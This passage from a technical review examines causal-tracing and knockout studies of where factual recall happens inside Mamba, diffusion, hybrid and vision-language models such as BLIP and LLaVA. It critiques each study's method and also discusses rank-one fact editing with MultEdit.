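When the researchers blocked the last token from passing information to itself in Mamba-1's final nine layers, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Knockouts over smaller windows of layers traced the rise to the last layer. The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it. The intervention may raise the probability of whatever answer the model already ranks first. Since the test contained only facts that the models get right, this would look like better recall.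 Running the same knockout on facts that Mamba gets wrong would show whether the wrong answers also rise to nearly 1. Until someone does that, effects in Mamba-1's final layers are poor evidence about the flow of facts.

### Slow and fast channels

Mamba's recurrent state also allows a test that transformers don't. The signal in each channel (Endy and colleagues call channels features) decays at its own rate, which depends on a learned value between 0 and 1. The share of an earlier token's signal that survives to a later token is this value raised to the power of the sum of the step sizes between them. If the step sizes add up to 10, a channel with the value 0.99 keeps about 90% of the signal (0.99¹⁰), and a channel with the value 0.5 keeps about 0.1%.

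The researchers sorted the channels by this rate and blocked the links from subject to last token in either the slowest-forgetting or the fastest-forgetting third. Blocking the slow third did almost as much damage as blocking all channels, while blocking the fast third did little. This was partly inevitable, since a channel that forgets within a few tokens can't carry a name to the end of a sentence. But it does show that a minority of channels carries most of the information from the subject to the last token, and a future trace could restore those channels separately. For links from the relation words, the first token or the last token, blocking either third had much the same effect.

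These knockouts test only how information moves between tokens. They leave out the gate and W_o, so they can't help identify which part of a Mamba block recalls the fact.

### Does reading from left to right cause the pattern?

Sharma and colleagues suspect that recall happens at the last subject token because the model predicts text left to right. If so, recall should stop favoring that token, or at least favor it less, in masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens and can use the whole prompt at every position.

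Park and Jo traced two such models. LLaDA-8B gives the cleaner test because its developers trained it from scratch instead of starting from a left-to-right model. Other results support its early MLP site at the last subject token. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one that set MLP outputs to zero, ranked LLaDA's layers in nearly the same order as the trace did (correlations of 0.90 and 0.95). Edits also worked best at that token.

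Left-to-right prediction may still make the pattern sharper. Facts to which a model assigns higher probabilities tend to give clearer traces, so Park and Jo compared facts with similar probabilities in the paired models. LLaDA's peak was 18–57% as high as LLaMA-3-8B's. Those two models differ in more than prediction order, but Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, and its peak was still only 41–72% as high as Qwen's. Further training on masked text seems to have spread recall out. In DiffuGPT-m, a small model converted from GPT-2-medium, the peak moved to the first subject token, although edits still worked best at the last one.

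*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* helps explain why the last subject token matters less in LLaDA than in left-to-right models. In a left-to-right model, the subject usually comes before the relation, so the subject tokens can't use information from it. In LLaDA, the first attention layer adds information about the relation's wording to the subject tokens. When subject tokens could attend only to the relation words in that layer, 84% of the layer's effect remained, compared with 21% when they could attend only to one another. This mixing happens at every subject token, so the fact should be accessible from any of them.

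The edits largely confirm this. On 1,000 test edits, changing LLaDA at the first subject token succeeded 97.5% of the time, against 98.2% at the last. On paraphrases, however, editing at the last token was clearly more successful, at 82.1% against 67.6%. The paper suggests that later subject tokens gather more of the surrounding context. When the experimenters hid the subject and showed the object instead, the early site moved to the object. Recall in LLaDA seems to start from whichever of the two names is visible, without requiring a recognition step at the end of the subject.

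In *TimeROME-DLM*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) found no early MLP site in LLaDA. Their trace located the effect in the hidden states of layers 8–19, early in the step-by-step filling-in. This is not strong evidence against Park and Jo's result, because Yao and colleagues averaged over only eight facts and restored one layer at a time, which hides the MLP effect in GPT-2 XL too. They also restored all subject tokens together, so their trace could not have shown a preference for the last one.

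The original conjecture is therefore too strong. Reading from left to right concentrates recall more strongly at the last subject token, but a bidirectional network also tends to recall facts at the subject, usually most at its last token.

### Models that mix attention and state-space layers

The conjecture also predicts that a left-to-right hybrid, with both attention and recurrent layers, will recall facts at the last subject token. No published study appears to have tested this with a causal trace of facts stored in the weights. The closest experiments use facts given in the prompt.

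In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied twelve hybrid and ordinary transformer models on questions that need two steps. For example, the prompt states that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then asks where the ball is. The researchers copied the last token's hidden state from one story into a second, in which Alice was somewhere else. If the copied state carried "Alice", the model should look up her location in the second story and give that. If it already carried the answer, the model should give her location from the first story.

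In hybrids that alternate the two kinds of layer, recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward until an attention layer used her name to look up the place. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of this lookup, although only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens are attention layers. Recurrent layers could sometimes also do the lookup. In some hybrids, writing a different fact into the recurrent memory after the last attention layer multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7.

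Afendulev and colleagues found a similar division when they combined the attention memory from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model took the requested value from the first context and the language of its answer from the second.

Hybrid models may not process stored facts in the same way. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tests the hybrid Qwen3.5-2B and a second model with prompts that state a dog's name and then ask for it. Restoring the subject token in the question recovered none of the answer at any depth, while restoring the token where the prompt had stated the name recovered all of it until the late layers. When the prompt contains the fact, the model can retrieve it from there without recalling anything at the subject. Tracing stored facts in a hybrid would require prompts that leave out the answer, as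 the original experiments on GPT-2 XL and Mamba did.

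## Noise added to the image: BLIP, LLaVA and later vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images, so an experimenter can corrupt either the image or the question. The most direct adaptation of the original experiment adds noise to the image and restores activations until the right answer returns. Researchers have tried this since 2023, with conflicting results. In one model only the last layers had an effect, in another nothing did, and in several others the middle layers mattered most.

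Most of these experiments use questions about something visible, such as the colour of a cow, so they show how a model uses information in the image. Testing factual recall in the sense of the Space Needle experiment requires a question like "Which city is this building in?", where the model has to recognise the building and then recall a fact that the picture doesn't contain.

### How an image enters a language model

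Both common designs for vision-language models start with a vision encoder, a separate network that turns each patch of the image into a vector. In one design, these vectors stay outside the text sequence, and cross-attention layers add a weighted mix of them to each text token's representation. BLIP works this way, as does Llama-3.2-Vision, which has cross-attention in 8 of its 40 layers. Other models, such as LLaVA, convert the patch vectors into visual tokens and place them in the same sequence as the question, where self-attention moves information from the image to the text.

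An image has far more tokens to corrupt than a factual sentence does. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, note that noise in a text prompt usually affects fewer than five tokens, while LLaVA has 576 visual tokens and a multimodal version of the language model Phi-2 has 729.

In a text prompt, restoring one clean vector at the last subject token can give later layers much of the information needed to produce the answer. An image has no obvious counterpart to that token. If an experimenter restores one of LLaVA's visual tokens, later layers still attend to the other 575 in corrupted form. Cross-attention causes a similar problem, since a restored text token receives information from the corrupted image again at the next cross-attention layer.

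### BLIP: an effect only in the last layers

BLIP has a question encoder, which combines the question with the image through cross-attention, and an answer decoder, which writes the answer from the encoder's output. Each has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Palit, Pandey and colleagues corrupted all 577 vectors that BLIP's vision encoder produces for an image. They then restored one text token at one layer, in the question encoder or in the decoder, and measured the normalised recovery of the right answer's probability.

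They traced 200 questions about colour, because BLIP answered 80% of such questions correctly, against 26% for locations and 3% for counting. (It often lost marks on counting by writing digits where the dataset expected words.)

Palit and colleagues used multiplicative noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. They describe a single draw for each image that multiplies every patch vector. If the draw is a single number, it stretches or shrinks the whole image encoding and reverses its sign about 42% of the time. This is quite unlike the independent noise that Meng and colleagues added to each word embedding. Palit and colleagues chose the value 5 after trying a range from 0.1 to 30, to avoid noise so weak that restoration was trivial or so strong that it was impossible. They say the role of the noise level remains unclear.

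In the question encoder, restoring a token had a substantial effect only at layer 11, where restoring any token helped. In the decoder, layers 9 to 11 mattered most. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process the image and the question separately until the final layer, or that the final layers may override useful information from earlier ones.

The architecture makes the second explanation plausible. A token restored at layer 5 takes in the corrupted image again in later layers before the decoder can use it, while a token restored at layer 11 goes straight to the decoder. Noise that makes the image vectors several times their normal size could easily outweigh the restored information in those later layers. The paper doesn't test this, but the possibility makes the late effect weak evidence that BLIP ignores the image until its last layers.

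### LLaVA: no recovery on factual questions

Basu and colleagues asked questions that do require stored facts, such as which city a pictured building is in or which films a pictured director has made. They added noise to the visual tokens and to the words that refer to the image, such as "this director". Restoring MLP or self-attention layers recovered nothing, even when they restored ten layers at a time. They concluded that this much noise is too hard to undo, and replaced words in the question instead.

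### Yes-or-no questions about objects

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, got clear results from noise, including in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They added noise to 500 photographs and asked the models whether each image contained an object that was present in the original. They measured the normalised recovery in the probability of "yes".

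They sorted the tokens into seven groups and restored a whole group at once, in one component of one layer. Three groups contained visual tokens: those showing the object, those before it and those after it. Three contained text: the start of the question, the object's name and the later words. The seventh contained only the last token.

In both LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat, attention at the last token had a strong effect in the middle layers. The effect of the MLP layers shifted with depth from the visual tokens showing the object to the words naming it, and then to the last token. The effect of hidden states shifted similarly, from visual tokens in layers 0–10 to the last token in layers 18–31.

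Li and colleagues tested the importance of the middle layers by taking the last token's attention and MLP outputs from the layers with the largest effects and adding them again in later layers. They scored the models on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether objects appear in an image. On its hardest questions, which are about absent objects that often accompany the ones shown, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.2%. Accuracy was 78.5% when the method was restricted to the first ten layers and 80.4% when it was restricted to the last ten.

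This is evidence that the middle layers matter, although Li and colleagues didn't test a version that used only those layers. Weighting the added outputs by the sizes of the traced effects contributed little, since accuracy was still 84.4% without the weights.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, applied noise to a wider range of designs. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and two sizes of InternVL3, using 1,000 of POPE's hardest questions for each model. Adding noise at three standard deviations to all the visual tokens reduced accuracy to about chance. They then restored one attention or MLP layer at a time and measured the logit difference between the right and wrong answers.

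They compared each layer's effect on questions the model answered correctly with its effect on hallucinations, where the model said that an absent object was present. Layers with larger effects on correct answers formed a "grounding pathway", mostly in the middle and late layers. Layers with larger effects on hallucinations formed a "hallucination pathway", concentrated in early layers and at both ends of the network.

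The depth pattern has exceptions. In Qwen3-VL, the strongest grounding component was the MLP in the first layer, and Llama's three strongest were all in the first third of the network. Of the 15 strongest grounding components across the five models, 13 were MLP layers. The other two were attention layers in Llama, one of them a cross-attention layer that brings in the image.

For hallucinations, restoring the grounding components pushed the models towards the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that these components carry the mistaken answer. A simpler reading is that restoration moves a corrupted run back towards the clean run's answer, right or wrong. Any component that carries the model's answer would then show the same effect, so the label "grounding" may be too strong.

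The components also overlapped heavily. On average, restoring a whole pathway had only 0.32 times the effect of its components' separate effects added together. Neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL had shown the opposite pattern. The two results aren't fully comparable, because Liu and colleagues summed the absolute values of the separate effects, so components that work against each other also lower the ratio.

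Liu and colleagues also tested scaling down the outputs of the hallucination pathway. This reduced hallucinations by 40–76% and accuracy by at most two percentage points. Scaling down random components didn't help, and removing the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance.

Llama's rate of answering "yes" about absent objects fell from 18.4% to 4.4%, but its accuracy stayed at about 85%. If half of the questions concerned objects that were present, as in the smaller set used for tuning, its rate of correct "yes" answers must have fallen from about 88% to 74%. By the same arithmetic, all five models lost at least as much accuracy on present objects as they gained on absent ones. Much of the improvement may therefore come from answering "no" more often. The shift isn't uniform, though, since on a second benchmark where the right answer was always "no", the method had little effect on questions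 about attributes in three of the five models.

### Why did noise work in some studies and not in others?

| Study | Question | Noise added to | Restored together | Output measure | Where restoration helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palit and colleagues | Colour of an object | All patch vectors | One text token, one layer | Normalised probability | Last layers |
| Basu and colleagues | Facts about the thing pictured | Visual tokens and referring words | One token, up to ten layers | Probability | Nowhere |
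| Li and colleagues | Is an object present? | Whole image | A group of tokens, one component | Normalised probability | Visual tokens early, last token from the middle layers |
| Liu and colleagues | Is an object present? | All visual tokens | One attention or MLP layer | Logit difference | Mostly middle and late layers for correct answers |

No study has varied these choices one at a time, so any explanation has to be inferred from the study designs. Noise strength is probably not decisive, because Liu and colleagues reduced accuracy to chance and still measured clear effects.

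The number of image tokens restored together probably matters. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), which studied conflicts between what an image shows and what a model expects, found that copying activations at the last token alone didn't work. Copying all the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers in nine models, while copying only the image tokens reproduced the full effect in the three larger versions tested. But grouping can't explain why Li and colleagues found a strong effect at the last token, which they restored on its own, while Basu and colleagues found none there.

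The type of question and the output measure are a better explanation for that difference. When the effect is measured as a change in probability, the same internal change can have a much larger effect on a yes-or-no question than on an open one. For example, if a restoration raises the right answer's logit by 2 relative to all alternatives, it multiplies that answer's odds by about 7.4. This raises the probability of "yes" from 0.3 in the corrupted run to 0.76, but raises the probability of "Seattle" only from 0.001 to about 0.007.

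Basu and colleagues added noise to both the image and the words that refer to it, while the other studies left the question intact. Factual questions also require an extra step, because the model must identify the building precisely enough to retrieve its location, while partial information may be enough to detect a dog. Researchers comparing vision-language models with their backbones have since used noise on factual questions too, so the need for a stored fact is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

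A useful test would be to ask LLaVA "Is this building in Seattle?", add noise only to the visual tokens, and measure the logit difference. This would still require factual recall but remove the other obstacles.

### Changing one thing in the picture

Even a clear trace can be hard to interpret, because noise damages everything in the picture at once. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the right answer was always "yes", so a component that signals only that the image contains recognisable objects could make that answer more likely without carrying any information about the particular object.

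Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced noise with pairs of images that differ in one semantic detail. In one pair, the clean image shows a puppy lying on grass and the corrupted one shows a goat lying on grass, and the model has to choose between the two animals. Other pairs changed the state of an object, such as whether a building is modern or ancient, or the emotion on a face. This is the visual counterpart of the subject swaps Sharma and colleagues used in Mamba, and it keeps both inputs natural.

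The researchers compared two ways of corrupting the image in BLIP, adding noise and substituting a different natural image. They found an effect only in the last MLP layer with noise, but in the middle layers with substituted images. Palit and colleagues' late result therefore seems to depend on the kind of corruption. A substituted image, such as one of a goat, also keeps entering through cross-attention, so this alone can't explain why the effect appears only in the last layers with noise. Noise may overwhelm a restored token more easily than a different natural image does.

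Golovanevsky and colleagues support the use of image pairs by noting that their results agree with earlier findings about middle layers. That argument is partly circular, since those findings are what one would want to test in a new kind of model. Their better evidence is that they got very similar results with pairs made by a different method, in which an image generator repainted part of a photograph.

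In LLaVA, restoring activations at "Assistant:", the end of the prompt, had the strongest effect. When the researchers changed the image, most of the attention heads that consistently mattered were in layers 14–20, though three were in later layers, the last in layer 31. Li and colleagues found a similar concentration in the middle layers using noise, so the importance of middle-layer attention at the last token doesn't depend on how one corrupts the image.

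Two photographs of different animals also differ in background and lighting. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) avoided these extra differences by editing only the relevant part of an image. A language model proposed a change, such as red to green, a segmentation tool outlined the object, and an image editor altered that region. The researchers inspected the edits, discarded about 10% of them, and kept only cases where the edit changed the model's answer from right to wrong. They traced LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP with 12,647 questions about objects, attributes and relations.

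Restoring visual tokens mattered most in layers 0–5, and the question text mattered most after layer 15. In between, the models combined the two, earlier for objects than for attributes or relations. At the last token, attention had its largest effect at layer 16 in LLaVA and layer 13 in InstructBLIP. The MLP effects peaked later, at layers 18 and 23 respectively. When Wang and colleagues translated the activations into words, the important attention layers produced clues such as "woman" or "ski", while the MLP layers produced "yes" or "no".

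They also strengthened helpful attention heads and weakened misleading ones, which raised average accuracy by almost five points in both models. However, they had selected the heads on the same questions, and on POPE LLaVA's accuracy rose by only 0.8 to 1.8 points. They selected the heads by disabling them one at a time, so the result is evidence about those heads more than about the layers in the trace.

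Image pairs limit the questions researchers can ask, because each pair needs a clear alternative answer. Wang and colleagues used only yes-or-no questions. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes pairs by flipping photographs horizontally. Flipping changes "left" to "right" and preserves everything else, but it works only for questions about position.

### Which tokens does the last token read?

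Restoring attention at the last token shows that useful information arrives there, but not where it comes from. Li and colleagues found that the last token's attention to the object's visual tokens and to its name rose sharply around layer 15. Blocking that attention can show whether the model needs it, which high attention alone cannot.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, blocked attention between groups of tokens in four LLaVA models, in windows of nine layers. They used six types of questions about things visible in the picture. In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, stopping the question tokens from attending to the image in about layers 0–4 cut the probability of the right answer by about 60% on average. Doing so around layer 10 caused a second, smaller drop. Stopping the last token from attending to the question had the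 largest effect in the middle layers, but stopping it from attending directly to the image had little effect on most question types.

The image information therefore passes through the question before reaching the last token. This agrees with the order Li and colleagues found for the MLP layers, from visual tokens to the object's name to the last token. The last token also depends less on direct input from the visual tokens than one might infer from the attention weights. The other restoration studies also found that the middle layers are important, but the exact depth varied. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the heads with the largest effects were mostly in layers 11–16 in LLaVA and 16–22 in InternVL.

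The route also bears on Golovanevsky and colleagues' claim that only BLIP's heads connect words to the matching parts of an image. They found a cross-attention head in BLIP that does this, but none among the important heads of LLaVA. They had selected LLaVA's heads by restoring activations at the end of the prompt. If the question tokens collect the object information around layer 10, the heads responsible could be among those they didn't select.

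Zhang and colleagues also separated the image patches that contain the object from the rest. The other patches mattered more in the first, larger transfer, while the object's patches mattered most in the second, around layer 10. In *Where To Look?*, S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) likewise found, across several models and kinds of corruption, that visual tokens with strong causal effects often lie outside the region a question asks about. Experiments that restore only the tokens showing an object can therefore miss much of the visual information the model uses to answer.

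## LLaVA and multimodal Phi-2: tracing factual questions by replacing words

After adding noise to the image had failed to produce a trace in LLaVA, Basu and colleagues kept the image unchanged and replaced the words in the question that refer to it, such as "this building", with the name of something else. Restoration then worked in the first four layers, slightly earlier than in a text-only model with the same backbone. They concluded that vision-language models retrieve stored facts from earlier layers than language models do. But the image is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so the early effect may only show where the model reads the phrase that refers to the image.

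### Visual and textual constraints

Basu and colleagues describe a question by its constraints, the words whose meaning a correct answer must satisfy. In "What city is the Space Needle in?", the constraint is "Space Needle". A visual constraint is a phrase that refers to something in the picture. In "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006?", paired with a photo of the director Christopher Nolan, "this director" is the visual constraint and "2006" is a textual one.

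The researchers built a dataset, VQA-Constraints, of 9,700 questions with a visual constraint and another 650 with both kinds. The questions with only a visual constraint come from three sources:

- 5,000 from OK-VQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions about photographs
- 1,500 about film directors, all of the form "Name a movie directed by this director?"
- 1,200 from the facts that Meng and colleagues had used, with a phrase such as "this building" in place of the subject and a picture of the subject from a web search

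These figures add up to 7,700, not 9,700. The researchers used GPT-4 to mark the constraints in the first and third sets, giving it 100 hand-marked examples from each, and checked the results. The third set, Multimodal Known, is the closest to the original experiment. Some OK-VQA questions, such as "What flavor is this pastry?", may need little more than recognition.

### Changing the words and keeping the picture

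The method, MultimodalCausalTrace, uses the usual three runs. In the clean run, the model receives a photo of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?". The corrupted run keeps the photo but replaces "this building" with "Taj Mahal". The new question still makes sense, and the model can answer it without the photo. In the restored run, the experimenters copy the clean output of an MLP or attention layer, or of several neighbouring layers, into the corrupted run at one token. They report the unnormalised indirect effect on the probability of "Seattle".

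Replacing words in the question can sharply lower the probability of the correct answer. When Basu and colleagues changed "this place" to "Paris city" in a question about a photo of Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, the probability of "Antarctica" fell from 0.86 to 0.003.

Sharma and colleagues also swapped words when they traced Mamba, but their swap removed the subject from the prompt. In LLaVA the subject is the building in the photo, and the swap leaves all 576 visual tokens intact. A restored token can therefore draw on a clean image in later layers, which it couldn't do if noise had corrupted those tokens. The restored activation also doesn't have to contain anything about the Space Needle.

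### Layers 1–4 and layers 4–7

Basu and colleagues traced LLaVA-7B on Multimodal Known. They also traced a text-only model with the same backbone, the Vicuna version of LLaMA-7B, on the original text questions. In both models, the effect was at the constraint.

| | LLaVA-7B | LLaMA (Vicuna)-7B |
|---|---|---|
| What identifies the subject | The photo | The subject's name |
| Does the corrupted run still contain it? | Yes | No |
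| MLP layers with an effect | 1–4 | 4–7 |
| Smallest window that gave a clear trace | 1 layer | 5 layers |
| Highest restored probability | 0.86 | 0.39 |

Restoring a single MLP layer was enough in LLaVA, although a window of three gave more consistent results across questions. With that window, early attention layers also had an effect at the visual constraint in all three parts of the dataset, but restoring attention layers one at a time had only a weak effect. Multimodal Phi-2, which has a different and smaller backbone, showed the same early sites with a window of one. However, no layer had an effect in one of the six attention traces the researchers show.

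The causal sites in LLaVA and LLaMA differ only slightly in depth. Both models have 32 layers, so LLaMA's layers 4–7 are early too, and the researchers' diagram labels the two sites "very early" and "early". The wider window also makes the LLaMA result less precise. If a five-layer window centred on layer 4 extends equally in both directions, it covers layers 2 to 6, and most of its effect could come from layers that also matter in LLaVA. Tracing both models with the same window would give a fairer comparison.

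The restored probabilities are also hard to compare, because they are not divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. A value of 0.39 would be a full recovery if LLaMA had given the right answer a probability of 0.39 in the clean run.

Basu and colleagues also infer from the smaller window that LLaVA uses less "parametric memory", meaning knowledge stored in its weights, to answer a visual question. But the window size only measures how many layers an experimenter must restore to overcome a particular corruption, and the corruption of the LLaMA prompt was more severe because it removed the only mention of the subject.

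### Recalling the fact or reading the phrase

Swapping words reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Part of that difference is that "this building" points the model to the picture, while "Taj Mahal" names a monument. The early MLP outputs at "this building" might encode little more than that the question is about a building in the picture. Copying them into the corrupted run could still restore "Seattle", because later layers could then attend to the intact photo, identify the Space Needle and retrieve its location. In that case, the fact could be stored in any layer after the restored one.

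Restoration might also work by interfering with the replacement. In the corrupted run, the early layers have to combine the pieces of "Taj Mahal" into a name. Overwriting their outputs could stop the model from recognising the monument, which would leave the photo as the best source for an answer.

Both explanations are inferences from the design of the experiment, and Basu and colleagues don't test them. They would explain the contrast with LLaMA even if the two models store facts in the same places. In LLaMA, a restored activation has to identify the Space Needle, because nothing else in the corrupted prompt does. In LLaVA, it only has to direct the model back to a picture that identifies the Space Needle, and a single early layer might be enough for this simpler task.

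Another possibility is that the first layers matter for almost any prompt. Zhang and Nanda disregard the large effects in the first three layers of their GPT-2 XL traces because GPT-2's first MLP layer strongly influences the output whatever the task. But this can't easily explain the whole result in LLaVA, because LLaMA has the same architecture and its trace peaked later.

The restored activations could contain some information about the picture, but the blocking experiments by Zhang, Yadav and colleagues suggest that the question tokens receive mainly general information about the image in the lowest layers. This makes it less likely that "this building" already represents the Space Needle in layers 1–4. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Too Late to Recall*, corrupting the image tokens instead of the words, and found no early site in LLaVA models.

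A further experiment would separate recall from reference. An experimenter could record the early MLP outputs at "this building" while the model processes a photo of the Colosseum, then copy them into the run with the Space Needle photo and the words "Taj Mahal". If the model answered "Seattle", the copied activations must have made it use the photo in that run, whereas if it answered "Rome", they must have carried information about the Colosseum.

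### Questions with two constraints

For questions with both a visual and a textual constraint, Basu and colleagues restored activations at the textual one, such as "2006". They saw an effect only when they restored a window of at least six layers. The effect extended from the early into the middle layers, for both MLP and attention layers. They take this to mean that such questions require more parametric memory.

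The need for a wide window may instead come from how the prompt was corrupted. The corrupted prompt has the wrong director and the wrong year, so restoring the year alone can't let the model identify Nolan's 2006 film. The "Nobel Peace" circuit of Heimersheim and Nanda has the same structure. However, "2006" comes after "this director" in the question, so by the middle layers of the clean run, attention may have moved information about the director to the year's tokens. Restoring a wide band of layers there would restore some of that information too. These results also come from far fewer questions, 150 from OK-VQA and 500 about films.

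### Which visual tokens pass information on?

To follow information from the image to the constraint, Basu and colleagues measured attention contributions. An attention weight gives the share of attention that token *i* pays to token *j*. The contribution also takes into account what *j* passes on. In layer *l* it is

*a*ᵢⱼ = Σ over heads of *A*ᵢⱼ (*h*ⱼ W_v) W_o

where *A*ᵢⱼ is the attention weight, *h*ⱼ is the hidden state of token *j* from the layer below, and W_v and W_o are the matrices that turn this state into the head's output. In a talk on the work, *Understanding Knowledge Storage and Transfer in Multimodal Language Models* (2024), the researchers specify that they track the length of this vector. With a single head, a weight of 0.1 on an output of length 20 gives a contribution of 2, more than a weight of 0.5 on an output of length 2. Unlike restoration, this is a measurement on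 an ordinary run. It shows how much a token adds, but not whether the answer depends on it.

Visual tokens 540–576 made the largest contributions to the last token of the visual constraint, and did so in LLaVA's first attention layer. Basu and colleagues suggest that these late tokens may summarise the image information relevant to the question. In the talk, they say the projection layer, which converts the vision encoder's output into visual tokens, gathers most of the visual information in these tokens.

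In LLaVA, the image comes before the question and each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the visual tokens can't depend on the question. The projection layer converts each patch's vector separately, so it can't move information between patches. If the late visual tokens do contain a summary of the image, it must have come from the vision encoder, which doesn't receive the question.

Position offers a simpler explanation. LLaVA divides an image into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and reads it row by row, so the last 36 tokens are the bottom row and a half of the picture. They are also the visual tokens closest to the question, and the backbone's rotary position embeddings tend to weaken attention between distant tokens. In *Beyond Text-Visual Attention*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,000 image–text pairs and found that, from the first layer on, text in LLaVA-1.5-7B attends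 most to late visual tokens. *ASAP* (2026), which also studies how to discard visual tokens, attributes the same bias to rotary embeddings rather than meaning.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the visual tokens that receive the most attention are the most useful. They kept only one quarter of the visual tokens at a time and scored the model on four benchmarks. In the lower layers, tokens from the centre of the image gave the best performance, even though the last quarter received the most attention. They measured the attention weight from the last text token, whereas Basu and colleagues measured a contribution that is calculated using attention weights. The late tokens' large contributions are therefore poor evidence that they carry most of the information the model needs. Blocking attention to those 36 tokens alone would show whether the answer depends on them.

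The largest contributions from the visual constraint to the last token of the question came much later, in layers 16 and 17. This agrees with the restoration studies that found middle-layer attention important at the end of the prompt, and with how text-only models move facts to the last token. Basu and colleagues find it counter-intuitive that the model would retrieve a fact in layers 1–4 and not pass it on until layer 16. The gap is less puzzling if the early layers only determine what the phrase refers to, because the model then still has to recognise the building and recall its location.

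The contributions in layers 16 and 17 were larger when LLaVA answered correctly. Their average distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the model's output probability gave 0.76.

### MultEdit: writing an answer into an early layer

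Basu and colleagues then edited the MLP layers that the trace had picked out. Their method, MultEdit, follows ROME in making a key *k* retrieve a new value *v* from the second matrix of an MLP layer. The key comes from the last token of the visual constraint, in one run on the image and question. MultEdit then looks for a new matrix *W*′ that minimises

‖*W*′*k* − *v*‖² + λ‖*W*′ − *W*‖²

The first term makes the key retrieve the new value, and the second keeps the matrix close to the original *W*. Setting the derivative to zero gives a solution in one step:

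*W*′ = (λ*W* + *vk*ᵀ)(λ*I* + *kk*ᵀ)⁻¹

which simplifies to

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (λ + *k*ᵀ*k*)

MultEdit is therefore also a rank-one edit. It leaves out *C*, the summary of keys from ordinary text that ROME uses to protect other entries. This makes the method simpler, since it doesn't require collecting such statistics for images and text together. But the edit now changes the output for any other key in proportion to its overlap with *k*.

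The researchers tested MultEdit on about 450 questions from Multimodal Known that LLaVA had answered wrongly, and on questions about rare landmarks from the Encyclopedic VQA dataset. A typical landmark question consists of an image of the Scottish island of Inchcolm and the text "In which country is this island located?".

| | Wrong answers | Rare landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer after the edit | 0.82 (0.07 before) | 0.83 |
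| The same for paraphrased questions | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Loss of accuracy on unrelated questions | 1.5% | 1.4% |

On the wrong answers, MultEdit beat two kinds of fine-tuning on all three measures. Among layers 0 to 5, editing layer 2 worked best, and editing early layers worked better than editing middle or late ones. Edits to middle and late layers still had some success, which Basu and colleagues compare with Hase and colleagues' finding that edits can succeed in layers where tracing shows no effect.

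The advantage of editing early layers matches the trace, but this is only limited evidence that LLaVA stores facts there. As in GPT-2 XL, the match is between averages and may not hold for individual facts. Part of the advantage would arise wherever the facts were stored, because an edit at the constraint has to take effect before information passes from the constraint to the last token, which happens mostly in layers 16 and 17. This would explain why late edits do worse than early ones, but not why middle edits also do worse.

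The choice of questions weakens the argument further. ROME's main test replaced facts with false ones, whereas MultEdit supplied answers that LLaVA had failed to give. LLaVA may have had no stored fact to replace for the rare landmarks. A successful edit shows that an early MLP layer can introduce an answer that the rest of the network will pass on, but not that LLaVA normally retrieves answers from that layer.

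It is also unclear what the edit attaches the new answer to. If the key in layer 2 reflects mainly the words "this island" and only slightly the picture, the edited model might place every island in Scotland. The reported tests could easily miss this, because the paraphrases reword the question but don't use a new photo, and the unrelated questions come from OK-VQA and the film set, where few are likely to be about which country an island is in. Testing the edited model on a different island and on a different photo of Inchcolm would show whether the new answer is tied to Inchcolm or only to the phrase "this island".

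## Vision-language models compared with the language models they were built from

Basu and colleagues concluded that LLaVA retrieves facts in its first few layers, earlier than a text-only model with the same backbone does. Venhoff and colleagues corrupted the image instead of the words and concluded nearly the opposite, that LLaVA recognises the subject of a picture only after the early layers in which its backbone recalls facts. They call this a two-hop problem, in which the model must recognise the Perito Moreno Glacier in a picture before it can recall that the glacier is in Argentina.

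### Facts recalled from a picture and from a name

Venhoff and colleagues first measured how much recall suffers when a picture replaces a name. They took images from a Wikipedia-based dataset and had GPT-4.1 write a question about the subject of each one, such as who invented it. Each vision-language model first had to name the subject, and the researchers discarded the images it got wrong. They then compared its answer to the question with the answer its backbone gave when it received the name as text. They collected 1,000 such questions for each of 14 models, including these eight:

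| Vision-language model | Accuracy from the name (backbone) | Accuracy from the picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% |

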